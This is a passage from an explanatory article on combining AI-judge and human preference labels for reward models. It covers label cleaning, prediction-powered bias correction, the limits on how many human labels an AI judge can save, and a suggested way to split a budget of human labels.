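The developers can then filter the data by leaving out the 3,000 most uncertain of those pairs. If these contain 900 errors, the remaining 7,000 pairs contain 450, and the error rate has fallen from 20% to 6.4%. A reward model trained on this cleaner set can generalise and correctly label many of the pairs that the developers left out.

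The ablations suggest that the method needs all these parts. With labels from GPT-4o mini on HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without human labels, it reached 75.7%. With human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out uncertain pairs, it reached 75.8%.

Flipping suspect labels is the riskiest part of cleaning. If 60 of 100 suspect labels are wrong, removing all 100 leaves no errors among them, while flipping them all makes the 40 correct ones wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic ways of cleaning preference data, and removal usually worked better than flipping. On HH-RLHF, models trained on the uncleaned data scored an average of 6.00 on a separate reward model. Removing the pairs with the smallest score gaps raised this to 6.33, while flipping them lowered it to 5.25.

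Flipping worked better in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks when trained on 26 million curated pairs, and 88.6 when they added pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the labels flipped. However, they had chosen which pairs to discard partly by using a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, so it seems sensible to have people check a random sample of the suspect labels before flipping the rest.

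### Choosing doubtful pairs and labelling them well

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) makes a theoretical case for asking people about near-ties, which it argues are informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. If the reward model already gives a 99% probability that people prefer one answer, another label will rarely change anything.

But a pair can be doubtful because the reward model lacks information or because people disagree. In the second case, one annotator's label is weak evidence of what others would prefer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) often found benefits from actively selecting comparisons when a program supplied perfectly consistent labels. With real labels from crowd workers, active selection did no better than random selection for any of the methods. These were control tasks rather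 than chat, but the RLTHF experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because Xu and colleagues had cleaned its labels beforehand.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used new human labels. Annotators verified a small set of pairs, which Liu and colleagues used to test the reward model and find its mistakes. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the closest human-labelled examples in their prompts. In a test of the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above that of language models alone.

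The gain also depended on how annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since scores varied by up to 0.6 points between data subsets. Giving them notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol that also included search engines and other tools raised it to 3.2. A few careful labels may therefore be more useful than many quick ones, even though each takes longer.

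### More AI labels don't remove a shared bias

RLTHF can miss errors that the judge makes consistently. If the judge prefers long answers, for example, the reward model learns that preference too. Wrong labels that favour long answers then get large positive gaps, so the method keeps them as confident. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of confident labels to catch such problems, but the sample contains less than 0.1% of the data.

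Collecting more AI labels doesn't help either, because it averages out only random errors. Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers to the old one's. An AI judge biased towards the new policy's longer answers compares 10,000 pairs and picks the new policy's answer in 58% of them. The margin of error is 1 point, but that doesn't include the error from the judge's bias.

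A small human sample can correct this estimate. People label 400 of the pairs, chosen at random, and prefer the new policy in 51%. On the same 400, the judge prefers it in 59%. The judge is therefore about 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The general formula is

$$\hat\theta = \bar z_n + \lambda\left(\bar g_N - \bar g_n\right)$$

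where $\bar z_n$ is the human result on the $n$ human-labelled pairs, $\bar g_n$ is the judge's result on those pairs, and $\bar g_N$ is its result on a separate, much larger set of $N$ pairs. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even with a biased judge.

If the judge and people disagree on 20% of the pairs, the results are:

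| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judge labels | 58.0% | 1.0 |
| 400 human labels | 51.0% | 4.9 |
| Both, with $\lambda = 1$ | 50.0% | 4.4 |
| Both, with the best $\lambda$ (about 0.59) | 50.4% | 3.9 |

So 10,000 AI labels help about as much as another 220 human labels would, but the gain can be much smaller. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested such corrections with 100 to 500 human labels on a dataset where language models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's. A standard correction barely improved on using human labels alone. A version that learned where the model's labels tended to match people's, and used them there, did significantly better.

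These corrections assume that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. If people label only doubtful pairs, the correction will treat the judge as equally bad on easy ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that in most work applying the method to AI evaluation, researchers choose pairs without regard to earlier results, although newer methods can handle adaptive selection. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues buy more human labels where the model's predictions are more uncertain. In general, developers can do this if every pair has a known chance of selection and they give more weight to pairs that were less likely to be chosen.

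### Correcting the bias during training

The same idea works on a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO. The judge labels a large set of pairs and also the $n$ pairs that people have labelled. The corrected loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat z)\; -\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\left[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\right]$$

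where $\ell(\hat z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with the judge's label and $\ell(z)$ is the loss with the human label. The second sum estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the first. The weight $w$ adjusts for human-labelled answers that come from different models than the AI-labelled ones.

The theory assumes that both sets have the same kinds of prompts, that the human-labelled answers cover the answers the policy might give, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The human labels must also be independent of each other. Under these assumptions, part of the error depends on the rate of disagreement between the judge and people, divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement reduces that part as much as doubling the number of human labels.

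Xia and colleagues tested this on summaries, using a small judge model they had altered to favour longer ones. With 20% trusted labels, mixing the two kinds of labels without correction gave a win rate of 71.8% against reference summaries, and the correction raised it to 74.6%. Using only trusted labels gave 81.6%. With 5% trusted labels, the correction raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%, but there was almost no gain according to a second judge. The trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5 rather than people, so the test shows that the method can correct one model's preferences towards another's.

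An unbiased correction has high variance when human labels are scarce, because it depends on a few noisy examples. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of any unbiased correction to the training gradient is at least $S/n$, where $S$ is the variance in the human-labelled gradients that the AI labels can't explain. Adding more AI labels can't lower this minimum.

Their method accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. With plenty of AI labels, the best weight on the human correction is

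$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the AI-labelled gradient. Suppose $S = 1$ and $B^2 = 0.01$. With 100 human labels, $a$ is 0.5, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased correction. With 1,000 human labels, $a$ is 0.91, and the error is only 9% lower. Accepting some bias therefore helps most when there are few human labels or the judge is already good.

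Frankel and colleagues trained reward models with human preferences on 5% of the pairs and labels from smaller reward models on the rest.

| Agreement of the labelling model with people | Human labels only | Simple mix | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

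The simple mix did worse than human labels alone once the labelling model was poor, which is a good reason to check a labelling model against human labels before using it. Oddly, in the last row, a labelling model that agreed with people no more often than chance still raised ABC-Align's accuracy by 5 points. Its labels should contain almost no useful information, so some of the method's advantage may come from something else, such as steadier training.

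Most of the paper's other experiments simulated the judge by flipping correct labels at random. This introduces noise rather than a shared bias, so these experiments are a weaker test of the correction.

### The factor-of-two limit

Bias correction can save only so many human labels when developers evaluate a strong model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a model whose answers are each right or wrong, and a judge that also marks them right or wrong. The developers want an unbiased estimate of the share that is right. With unlimited judge labels and a random sample of true labels, the judge can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most

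$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers are, and at least half the time. Then $\tau$ is at most 2, so the developers still need at least half as many true labels as they would without a judge.

Developers can't tell from a judge's agreement rate how many labels it will save. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge marks 90% of the answers correctly, making 100 mistakes. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and $\tau$ is 1.8. If it misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.20 and $\tau$ is 1.25.

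In tests on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, using an AI judge often reduced the number of human labels needed by well under a factor of two, even at best. The maximum reduction exceeded two only when strong judges assessed much weaker models. It also rises if judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it assesses could reduce the human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

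The theorem is about measuring one model's average score, so it doesn't contradict RLTHF's claim to need only 6 to 7% of the labels. A reward model can apply what it learns from one human label to many similar pairs, and training doesn't require unbiased estimates. The theorem also assumes random sampling, whereas RLTHF chooses its pairs. But *ABC-Align* has a closely similar variance floor for training, where the number of human labels limits how precise an unbiased correction can be. Every trained policy also eventually needs an evaluation, and the theorem can apply directly to that.

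### A budget rule

Suppose a team can buy 3,000 careful human labels. A reasonable way to start is to divide them like this:

| Use | Labels | Which pairs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test | 1,000 | Random prompts, with answers from the old and new policies | Sampling theory and the factor-of-two limit |
| Judge calibration | 600 | Random pairs from the training data | Sampling theory and experiments on bias correction |
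| Doubtful cases | 1,400 | Pairs where the reward model is unsure or contradicts the judge | RLTHF, with cleaned labels |

The proportions come from reasoning, since none of these studies compared ways to divide a budget between testing, calibration and training. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derive an optimal split for a different problem, in which people can either supply the true label or say which of two AI outputs they prefer.

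Labels for the final test are the first priority because without them the team can't tell whether the other labels helped. A thousand comparisons give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The team has to set aside money for these labels in advance, because it can't collect them until the new policy has been trained and can produce answers. Using them to choose between training runs would make the result look better than it is.

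The calibration labels show where the judge differs from people. With 600 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is again about 3 points, but it rises to about 11 points for a type of request with only 50 pairs. Because the pairs are chosen at random, they also include confident labels, where RLTHF would miss a shared bias. The calibration labels can also supply the correction in Xia and colleagues' method or *ABC-Align*. If the team trains on these labels or puts them in the judge's prompt, it needs other labels to measure the improvement.

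If calibration reveals a strong shared bias, people should label random pairs instead of doubtful ones, and training should correct for the bias. If annotators often disagree on the doubtful pairs, clearer instructions or second opinions are probably worth more than new pairs. Requests with a reliable automatic check need few or no human training labels.

It also makes sense to buy the 1,400 labels in two batches. Xu and colleagues found that labelling in repeated rounds beat labelling everything at once by up to 4.2 points, but that splitting the budget into smaller batches brought no clear benefit. After the first 700 labels, the team can retrain the reward model and test it on held-out calibration pairs. If accuracy hasn't improved, it's probably better to use the remaining labels on random pairs.
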